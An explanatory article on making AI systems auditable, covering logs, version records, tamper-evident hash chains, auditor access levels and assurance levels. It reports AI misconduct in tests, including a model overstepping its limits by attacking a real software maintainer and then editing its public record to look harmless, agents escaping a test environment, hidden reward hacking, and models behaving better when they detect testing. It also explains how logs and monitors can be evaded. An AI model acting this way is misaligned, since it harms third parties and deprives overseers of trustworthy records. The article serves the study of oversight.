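# Auditability of AI systems: voluntary transparency and legal mandates

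## What auditability is and why developers are asked to provide it

An AI system is auditable when someone outside the company that built it can check what the company says about it. The developer holds most of the evidence needed for that check: how it trained and tested the model, which versions it released, what filters it added, and what the system did in use. Whether an outsider can reach that evidence and trust it depends largely on choices the developer made long before anyone asked for it. Developers face growing pressure to make those choices with auditing in mind. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit, describes calls for independent assessment from policymakers, industry leaders and advocates.

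### Audit, evaluation, transparency, auditability

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found that people often use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) and "assurance" interchangeably. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* adds that a law calling for an "audit" may mean either a company's self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. The meaning of "audit" has also changed. In *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), an audit treated the system as a black box and examined only its inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the audits it calls for in nearly the opposite way, by "deep, secure access to non-public information".

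An *audit*, as the term is used here, is a structured check of a claim or practice against a stated standard. Someone other than the people who did the work carries it out and reports a conclusion. *Evaluation* is broader and covers any measurement of a model, a system or the organisation behind it, whoever does the measuring. *Transparency* is the availability of information. *Auditability* means that the evidence needed for an audit exists, that an outsider with suitable access can reach it, and that there are grounds to trust it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from both transparency and explainability. An independent examiner can assess a system against a standard even if the system is closed to the public and its individual decisions are hard to explain.

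Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses requests for help with weapons.

If a developer publicly reports that its model refused almost every test request, readers learn what the company is willing to state in public. That has some value, since a false statement may later hurt the company. But readers do not learn whether the requests were hard, whether the version on sale is the version tested, or whether the company left out a worse result. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

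Testing from outside reveals more, because a researcher with an ordinary account can send a few thousand requests, and a single detailed, dangerous answer refutes the claim as stated. A long run of refusals supports the claim only for those requests, on that version, in that week. The researcher also cannot tell whether selected customers receive a version with fewer safeguards.

An auditor would first establish which versions, kinds of request and period the claim covers, what counts as a refusal, and what failure rate is tolerable. The auditor would then compare the claim with the full set of test runs (including the unflattering ones), the filters actually in force and perhaps a sample of real traffic, and would report a conclusion. Even a favorable conclusion would not prove that nobody will ever find a wording that gets past the refusals.

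*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) defines a claim as auditable when four things are fixed in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The claim can then be judged supported, contradicted or undecidable. One authenticated exception contradicts a universal claim even if other records are missing, but supporting the claim requires evidence that the records captured every relevant case. If a developer overwrote its record of which weapons filter was running in March, its claim about that month is probably undecidable, even if it cooperates fully in June.

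A lot of outside work on AI models is not auditing in this sense. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that developers also bring in third parties for specialist knowledge or extra help during busy periods of testing, and that this work is less about evaluating the developer's safety claims. A developer can therefore truthfully say that outside experts tested its model even if no one audited it.

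An *auditing hook* is anything a developer builds into a system or its development process so that someone can check it later, such as a log, a version record or a test interface. For the weapons claim, useful hooks would include a dated record of the filters used for each release and an interface for auditors to rerun the developer's tests. For agents (AI systems that take actions such as sending email or running code), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build logging that captures inputs, tool use, outcomes and reasoning. It recommends that the companies deploying the agents configure that logging to their setting and protect it from tampering.

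### Early history

The idea of auditability predates today's large models. In January 2017, the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, included auditability among seven principles for algorithms. Its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* asked institutions to record models, algorithms, data and decisions so that they could be audited in cases of suspected harm. Another early list, *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, asked for documentation, suitable programming interfaces and terms of use that permit outside scrutiny.

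Kroll and colleagues made the engineering case the same year. In the US diversity visa lottery, one of their examples, an official could rerun a program that draws random numbers until a favoured applicant wins, and publishing the code would not reveal this. They proposed designing the system so that it can prove which rule it applied, partly through cryptographic commitments, which fix a rule before the draw without revealing it. They therefore concluded that "accountability must be part of the system's design from the start".

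Meanwhile, outsiders were auditing deployed systems without their makers' help. Journalists at ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a tool the US justice system used to predict reoffending, and researchers found that commercial facial analysis made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) objected that such audits usually happen after the harm and cover only outputs. They proposed that a dedicated team of employees audit a system before launch and produce documents at each stage that third parties could later use. But Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, and that companies rarely share the results.

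*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) moved the focus from ethical principles to *verifiable claims*, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine. It criticized the lack of traceable logs of how AI systems were designed, developed and operated. Its ten recommendations included a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party auditing, and standards for audit trails in safety-critical uses.

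### What each party can see today

The developer sees the most, but only what it chose to record. A business customer, which builds a product on the developer's model, sees the documentation, the model's answers to its own users and whatever else its contract provides. It can log its own product thoroughly and still know little about how the developer tested the model. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2026 that an audit of such a customer is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

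An auditor sees only what the developer agrees to share. The developer Anthropic gave METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 to review. METR (2026) listed the public and non-public evidence separately, so readers can tell which parts of the case rest on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Such access usually depends on one-off contracts with private terms, and according to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the auditor's work.

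Regulators can demand only the access that a statute gives them, and governments need developers' agreement for anything more. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release under such voluntary arrangements, and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

The public sees released products, the developer's own reports on them and anything auditors publish. It sees almost nothing of models that companies run only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered these internal models, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. In it, METR states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR has less reason than the companies to misrepresent what was removed.

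### The argument for building hooks

The case for asking developers to build hooks runs as follows:

1. Outsiders cannot check many important claims about AI systems unaided.
2. Much of the evidence that would settle those claims disappears unless someone records it at the time.
3. Many of the people who bear the risk have no contract through which to demand that evidence.
4. So developers should design their systems and processes for audit.

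Outsiders need developers' help to answer some questions about an AI system but not others. The COMPAS and facial-analysis studies did not need it because they examined outputs, which the researchers could obtain themselves. Outsiders do need help to check claims about process ("we tested every version before release"), claims that something never happened, and systems they cannot access. Kroll and colleagues rank black-box testing as the least powerful available method. They add that even full disclosure of a rule leaves people wondering whether that rule was actually applied to them.

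The clearest support for the concern about lost evidence comes from work on agents. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if compliance with a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can decide compliance from the log, however many other events it holds. For example, if a log lists every payment but has no approval field, an auditor cannot tell from it whether a person approved each one. Records can also be lost later. Zhao constructs a case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The server that should hold the approvals lost an hour of its log during a storage migration, and the agent's own record of an email from that hour names no approval. An auditor therefore cannot determine whether a person approved that email.

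Much of the evidence, though not all of it, is lost if nobody records it at the time. In experiments, Nian and colleagues partly recovered information about who was responsible for an action after the ordinary logs were gone. A developer that keeps an old model can also rerun an old test on it, but this won't show what staff knew on the day they decided to launch or which warnings they had read. Recording need not slow a system much. Nian and colleagues found that checking an agent's actions before they ran and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

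A large customer can ask for test results before it signs a contract, and an insurer can refuse coverage (some already exclude harms from AI), but someone injured by a weapon that a model helped to design never had a contract to negotiate. Bystanders also can't count on customers to bargain for them, since a customer mostly wants a product that works and may not care what the model does for other people.

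A duty to *design* for audit also assumes that audit mechanisms built early are better than those added late. Kroll and colleagues think the difference is large, because the tools available during construction can establish things that later additions cannot. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) gives a practical version of this argument. Vehicle cybersecurity rules already require end-to-end traceability in car software, while agents in power grids, robotics and communication networks face no equivalent requirement. Without a standard set in advance, the paper predicts that the first such requirement will follow an incident and force a retrofit.

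One objection to auditability is that developers have secrets worth keeping, and detailed results of weapons tests could help malicious readers. This is a stronger objection to publishing everything than to audits, since an auditor can read in confidence and publish a conclusion. Cost is harder to answer, because if only the careful companies pay for audits, they carry an expense that their rivals avoid. An audit is also only as good as the standard it applies. Kroll and colleagues concede that proving a rule was applied consistently does not make it a good rule, and Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that some important claims cannot be verified at all. The argument for auditability seems sound as a case for making checks possible, but it does not show that a checked system is safe.

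### Voluntary or mandated

Who should ensure that developers build the hooks is a separate question. On the *voluntary route*, a developer builds them and opens them to outsiders by choice or under a pledge that no court enforces. On the *mandated route*, a law requires the developer to keep records, publish information or submit to an audit, and sets a penalty for failing to comply. In practice, the options form a scale with at least five steps.

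1. **Unprompted publication.** The developer releases evidence that nobody obliged it to release. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the risk from the company's own deployed models, and Anthropic published the report with one internal review and one by METR. The authors called it practice for possible future obligations under the company's own safety policy.
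2. **Public pledge.** The developer says in advance what it will do, as in a safety policy of that kind. Breaking the pledge costs reputation, and the developer can usually rewrite it.
3. **Voluntary audit with legal standing.** The developer may decline the audit, but the law attaches something to it, such as a reduced penalty. Some schemes rely on an *independent verification organisation*, a private auditor that a government has designated as competent.
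4. **Required disclosure.** A law specifies what the developer must record, publish or hand over, without necessarily making an outsider check it. The logging duty in the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest, sits around here.
5. **Required audit.** An outsider must examine the system or the company. Under the same Act, certain high-risk systems, biometric ones among them, need an assessment by an independent body that a member state has designated.

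Legal force rises along this scale, but scrutiny does not necessarily get deeper. METR read unredacted material without a statute requiring access, while a developer can satisfy a disclosure law with a thin public summary. The steps also serve different purposes. Bogen observes that commercial developers tend to see assessment as a way to manage business risk, whereas public-interest advocates want it to support enforcement by regulators. To enforce a rule, regulators may need to prove a specific set of facts or show that a result passed a fixed threshold, so a log that reassures a customer may be of little use in court.

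## Logs, version records and test interfaces

A developer that wants outsiders to check its claims needs to give them several means of doing so, because no single record supports every claim it might make. A log of conversations can show how a model answered, but outsiders would need another record, such as the minutes of the release meeting, to check who approved its release.

### Logs of use and of agents' actions

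A usage log records the prompts and replies that pass through a system, with the time and account for each. For an agent, the log also needs to include each tool call, its result and any approval a person gave. The developer and its business customers keep separate logs, so an auditor may need both. An auditor can use these logs to test claims about a system's conduct over a period, such as a claim that an agent never sent an external email without approval.

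*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI systems leave extensive logs, written reasoning and other intermediate outputs, which can make their work easier to audit than the same work done by people. Companies can also watch agents continuously, which human staff would not accept. However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who must follow a large number of intermediate actions that arrive faster than they can meaningfully review them.

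Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much material an investigation can involve. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts (full records of individual runs) for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests, and found three. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the flagged ones.

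The first search had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The instructions in these tests told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A log of the intended settings would have wrongly shown no internet access, so a useful log also records actual network traffic.

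Leaving the review to AI also risks a circular dependence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that if AI systems help to write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI, a misbehaving system could attack those tools, and they would no longer count as an independent safeguard.

### Version and configuration records

An auditor can learn little from a logged answer without knowing what produced it. A product's behaviour depends on the model's weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the filters, the tools and the sampling settings. The developer can change any of these without changing the product's name. A version record labels every output with an identifier for each of these components.

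The identifier can be a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte fingerprint, so fingerprints for the weights, the system prompt and the filter settings would add only 96 bytes to each logged answer. Most of the expense comes from keeping the files themselves, along with software and hardware that can still run them.

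These records let an auditor check whether the version on sale is the one the developer tested. They also show when an audit is out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. That requires someone to monitor the configuration for drift.

A developer's version record may identify the model exactly but omit the prompt and filters that a business customer added. Even with a complete record, an auditor may not be able to reproduce an answer word for word, because models usually generate text partly at random. An auditor who reruns a test should therefore compare failure rates across many answers, not single replies.

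### Training and data records

Training records show where the data came from, what the developer filtered out, the settings of each run, and the behaviour that training rewarded. They also include copies of the model saved during training. An auditor could use these records to test a claim that the developer removed dangerous biology papers, or that the questions in a published benchmark were not in the training data. Few outsiders read them, because developers regard data and training methods as trade secrets.

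In practice these records are often poor. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to see documenting data as time-consuming and optional, especially when they work on several projects at once, and that datasets from outside vendors can introduce undocumented labelling errors. Even a good list of sources does not show what slipped past a filter, so the auditor has to search the data or have the developer search it. A fingerprint of a dataset shows that nobody has changed the files since it was taken, but not that the developer trained this particular model on them.

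### Records of decisions and internal use

Some claims are more about people than models, such as the claim that a safety committee read the test results before a launch, or that no team used a model internally before it passed its tests. To check these claims, an auditor needs dated records of who decided, what evidence they had, who objected and who overrode a rule. To check claims about internal use, the auditor also needs a register of which teams and agents ran which model, and with what permissions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists release gates, escalation and safety committees among the subjects a company's own auditors could examine.

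Outsiders see little of how AI labs control their internal use of models. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis of who controls this use. The analysis found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but no public record of who can withdraw the model. Someone inside the company may well hold that power, but an outsider cannot confirm it.

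Decision records take up hardly any storage, but staff who expect an auditor or a court to read their notes may stop writing down their doubts. Minutes can also list every decision but leave out the reasons, which auditors often need.

### Test interfaces

Logs record what a model has done. To find out what it would do in other situations, an evaluator has to run it, and an ordinary account is often not enough. The product's filters hide the model's own tendencies, and the developer may suspend an account that sends thousands of dangerous requests. A test interface lets selected evaluators send many requests to a specified version, switch off safeguards and sometimes read the model's full written reasoning.

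The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had this kind of access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. For AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), evaluators turned off the model's cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) to measure what it attempted when nothing blocked it. An auditor checking a claim about the public product would have to repeat the tests with the filters on.

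Such an interface takes staff time to run and exposes an unfiltered model to more people. The results can also be misleading. A developer could give evaluators a better-behaved version than the one it sells, and a dishonest developer could send a false fingerprint with it. The model may also detect that it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in 89% of simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. The model may behave differently when it takes a task to be real.

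### Tamper-evident storage

All these records are useful only if nobody has quietly changed them. A *hash chain* makes changes visible. The system computes a fingerprint for each entry from two things, the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

h(n) = H( h(n−1), e(n) )

Here e(n) is the nth entry, h(n) is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. Each fingerprint depends on the previous one, so changing an entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones.

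Suppose a developer logs the strictness of its weapons filter, on a scale from 0 to 100, as 80, 35 and 80 on three days. Each entry gets a fingerprint from a toy hash function, which multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. Starting from 0, the fingerprints are 80, 595 and 245, and an auditor keeps a copy of the last one. Months later, the developer hides the low setting by changing the 35 to 80 and recomputing the chain. The last fingerprint is now 560, which doesn't match the auditor's copy, so the auditor can tell that the log was changed.

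| Day | Original entry | Fingerprint | Altered entry | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 35 | 595 | 80 | 640 |
| 3 | 80 | 245 | 80 | 560 |

The chain now ends in 560 but the auditor's copy reads 245, so the auditor knows that someone altered the log. With arithmetic this simple, that person could hide the change with a third entry of 765, which would bring the chain back to 245. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute entry with a matching fingerprint.

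A developer that holds the only copy of a hash chain can rewrite all of it, so it has to publish the latest fingerprint or send it to an outsider, such as an auditor, at regular intervals. This adds little overhead, and the tamper-evident records that Nian and colleagues tested added only milliseconds. But a hash chain cannot be used to detect an entry that was false when the system wrote it, or an event that nobody logged.

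### Why many hooks cannot wait

A fingerprint computed today proves that a file exists today, but not that the company was using it in March. If a developer starts its hash chain after a dispute begins, the chain can protect the log from later changes but cannot show that the existing entries are genuine.

Other hooks have to be set up early for different reasons. Nobody can reliably rebuild a missing record of training data from the finished model, because its weights do not contain a list of the documents it learned from. A company that never asked its users whether auditors could read their conversations may have no lawful way to share them. The test interface is the main exception, because a developer can build one later if it has kept its old weights and filters.

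### The July 2026 incident

One incident shows how much investigators can reconstruct when they have several of these records. In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks in 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of those runs, AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that went beyond the test and reached the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious sequence, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

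On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network. The institute had no monitoring specific to the evaluation. Staff opened the agent's records within minutes, found the malicious submission, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on July 25, so some of the evidence went unread for about three days. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for behaviour it might have missed.

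AISI's own transcripts were especially important because the agent had edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code. An investigator with only the public page would have relied on a record the agent could change, which is a good reason to store an agent's log where the agent cannot edit it. The configuration also mattered because, in a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs with adequate instructions, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain its behavior.

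In October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the main transcript in detail and then the other eight in which the model overstepped. The two groups discussed their findings as they worked, so the analyses were not fully independent.

A central question was whether the model had sincerely taken the maintainer for a simulated character. In its reasoning it had called the people it was attacking "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested this by replaying the episode:

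1. They took the saved transcript up to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
2. They used the standard process by which a long-running agent condenses its earlier work into a summary, so that the model could resume from that point.
3. They edited the summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
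4. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator producing the tool results, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. But with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. These results suggest that an honest mistake doesn't fully explain the attacks. The researchers think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". All of its clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who uses such an assistant could have the same file.

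The researchers used each record for something the others could not provide. They started the replay from the transcript, and the simulator drew on it to produce realistic tool results. Access to the same model let them change one piece of information at a time, whereas the transcript alone would have shown them only one course of events. The written reasoning showed how the model justified its actions, which they could not have learned from the actions alone. Järviniemi and colleagues call this reasoning crucial to understanding the incident at all.

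They still could not establish the cause. They suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, but they lacked the training information and experimental data needed for a confident explanation. Detailed logs of the model's actions could not make up for missing records of how the developer trained it.

### How training can spoil written reasoning

The reasoning that helped AISI so much is an unusual kind of log because the system under investigation generates it. Logging software records a tool call regardless of what the model writes about it, but training can change the model's written reasoning.

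*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) rose by 26%, while hacking-related wording in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

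An auditor who counted the model's admissions would have reported a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

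Reasoning that training has made unreliable looks just like sound reasoning in an archive. A developer that wants auditors to rely on a model's reasoning should therefore record, for every training run, whether any reward or penalty could depend on that reasoning. If one did by mistake, copies of the model saved before and after would let an auditor measure the damage. The action log also has to be complete without the reasoning, because an auditor would check the reasoning against it.

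Reasoning can mislead even without such a penalty. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, in a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have failed to flag the model's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made it seem justified. The problem may be growing, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) found that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

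### Logs and users' privacy

The more complete a log is, the more it reveals about people who never agreed to an audit. Users ask chatbots about illnesses and debts, and companies give agents access to their email and source code. Anything a developer stores for auditors could also reach a thief or a curious employee. The EU's data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, but its AI Act requires them to keep logs for high-risk systems.

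Deleting logs early protects users but can destroy evidence. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and a rule to delete everything after 90 days would have erased the record of it. That record came from a test, not a customer's conversation. A developer can keep records of tests and of its own internal agents for years with little effect on users' privacy, and delete customers' conversations much sooner.

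Even test records can contain sensitive information about third parties, as AISI's did about real software maintainers. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. All the results that Järviniemi and colleagues report come from the unredacted transcripts, so it is unclear how much an outsider could have established from the redacted ones.

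For customers' conversations, a developer could store names separately and give the auditor only a code for each account. The auditor could then see that two requests came from the same account without being told whose it was, although people often identify themselves in what they write. The developer could also keep the full text of a random sample of conversations, and only the version fingerprints and filter results for the rest. A sample is useful for estimating how often common failures happen, but it can easily miss rare ones. If something goes wrong in 10 conversations a month and the developer keeps a random 1% of all conversations, the sample will miss all 10 in about 90% of months.

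Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of the audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarize or analyze material that is too sensitive to share. The second method requires the auditor to trust the AI system and whoever set it up. A developer could also run the auditor's search itself and return only totals, but the auditor would then need some assurance that the search covered the whole log.

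A hash chain can reveal whether anyone has removed a log entry while still allowing the developer to delete the conversation itself. The chain can store a fingerprint of each conversation combined with a secret random number, rather than the text. The random number stops anyone from guessing a short message and checking the guess against the fingerprint. If the developer later deletes the text and the number, the chain still shows that the entry existed, but an auditor can no longer find out what the conversation contained.

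## How much access an auditor needs and how to grant it safely

A developer can keep excellent records but show an auditor very few of them. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the researchers worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Under these terms, an auditor can answer some questions well but cannot answer others at all.

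### Grades of access

An auditor with *black-box* access can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. As in the earlier weapons example, this kind of testing can prove that a failure exists but not that it never happens. The auditor can also estimate how often the failure happens on the kinds of input tested. However, the auditor cannot tell whether the model itself refused a dangerous request or a filter stopped it, which matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter.

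*Grey-box* access adds some information from inside the model. It might include the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, or some of its *activations*, the numbers each layer computes while producing an answer. An auditor could then see that a model had come close to complying with a request before refusing it, or look for signs that it was lying. The auditor still cannot change the model or examine all of it.

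*White-box* access lets an auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and train it further. Gradients show how a small change to an input would change the output. This access supports conclusions about the worst case, such as whether a little retraining brings back dangerous knowledge that the developer tried to remove. But the auditor may still not know whether the developer tested the model before launch or whether customers are using this model.

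To answer those questions, an auditor needs documents, data and conversations with staff. An auditor can use these to establish what the developer did and knew, and can often trace a fault to its source, but learns little about how the finished model behaves. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues give the example of a system that helps employers decide whom to hire. The same training data can produce a discriminatory system or a fair one, depending on how the developer uses the data. They also think that disclosing the training procedure is the most likely way to reveal trade secrets.

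### The 2024 argument against black-box audits

As far as the public knew at the start of 2024, outside auditors of leading models had worked only from inputs, outputs and a few documents. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was too little. An auditor who can only send inputs has to guess which ones matter, and tends to miss failures that ordinary tests do not trigger, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted during training). A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with access to gradients can compute the inputs most likely to break the model. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading closed models of 2023, by computing them on open models with white-box methods and then trying them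 on the closed ones.

White-box methods find failures that a person would be unlikely to think of, which supports giving auditors that access, but an auditor without access to a closed model's weights can apparently find some of the same failures by using an open model. The case for letting auditors train a model further is stronger. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of large models by training them on a small number of harmful examples, so a long record of refusals through an ordinary account is little evidence of what a thief could do with the weights.

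Internal access may also help an auditor show that a model doesn't have a particular problem. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it didn't. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander. Casper and colleagues concede, however, that such methods are still imperfect.

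Cen and colleagues take a less strict view, arguing that black-box access is "more than enough" in many cases. It tests the product as a whole, as a crash test does a car, and requires less technical skill from the auditor. This seems right for claims about ordinary use, such as whether a hiring tool favours one group. Unlike cars, however, some AI models behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

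Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment on OpenAI's model o3. When the researchers removed reasoning in which the model suspected a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor with an ordinary account cannot edit a model's reasoning, and reading it would not be enough to detect test awareness reliably. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's internal workings at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% in what the model wrote. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in wider access, but the Mythos figures come from Anthropic, the model's developer.

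### What access, data and computing power each add

Goyal and colleagues asked in November 2026 how far other resources can make up for missing access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to stand in for human auditors. They varied how much of the target model each probe could see, how many queries it got, and its size, which was their measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

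For the first task, a probe had to estimate a *fairness gap*:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

A hiring model that gives two groups average scores of 0.62 and 0.54 has a gap of 0.08. In one study, researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of many sizes. Raising the number of queries, within a range of 4 to 100, cut the average error in estimating the gap by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Using a larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and internal access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With a true gap of 0.08, an auditor would gain much more from extra queries than from internal access, which makes sense because the gap is a difference in the model's outputs.

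The second task involved a dishonest developer, who answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the verdict without looking odd. Probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes that saw only the model's final verdicts stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, adding the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, adding activations from the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding those from the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05, to about 0.69. That is too low to accuse anyone of fraud over a single answer. An auditor with the weights could rerun the query and compare the answers, but the study didn't test access beyond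 activations.

In the third task, probes had to spot lies by four open language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. They learned from cases in which an instruction had told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. Access and data could partly stand in for each other, as the average AUROC shows:

| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
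| One hidden layer as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less on average, and with 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035. Probes that used only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule that set the same amount of access for every model would suit some of them badly.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Where a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, two of the probes did no better than chance, and deeper access made the results worse. An auditor with an excellent lie detector for one situation should therefore not certify that a model is honest in general.

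Auditors can use these findings to negotiate access. If a developer refuses to expose activations, the auditor can ask for more queries instead. These would recover much of the loss in lie detection, but none of it if the developer swaps answers. The findings do not overturn the 2024 argument, because Goyal and colleagues did not test gradient-based attacks, further training or access to documents. Their probes also learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor often lacks.

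### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much access the auditor had. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Their cost figures are rough estimates, and the last column gives their forecasts at the time.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Duration and cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
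| AAL-1, limited | Several model versions through an interface, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
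| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; records of computing use; any system or decision | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Years; several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All this, plus hardware checks, tamper-evident logs throughout and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown break in well-studied cryptography | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

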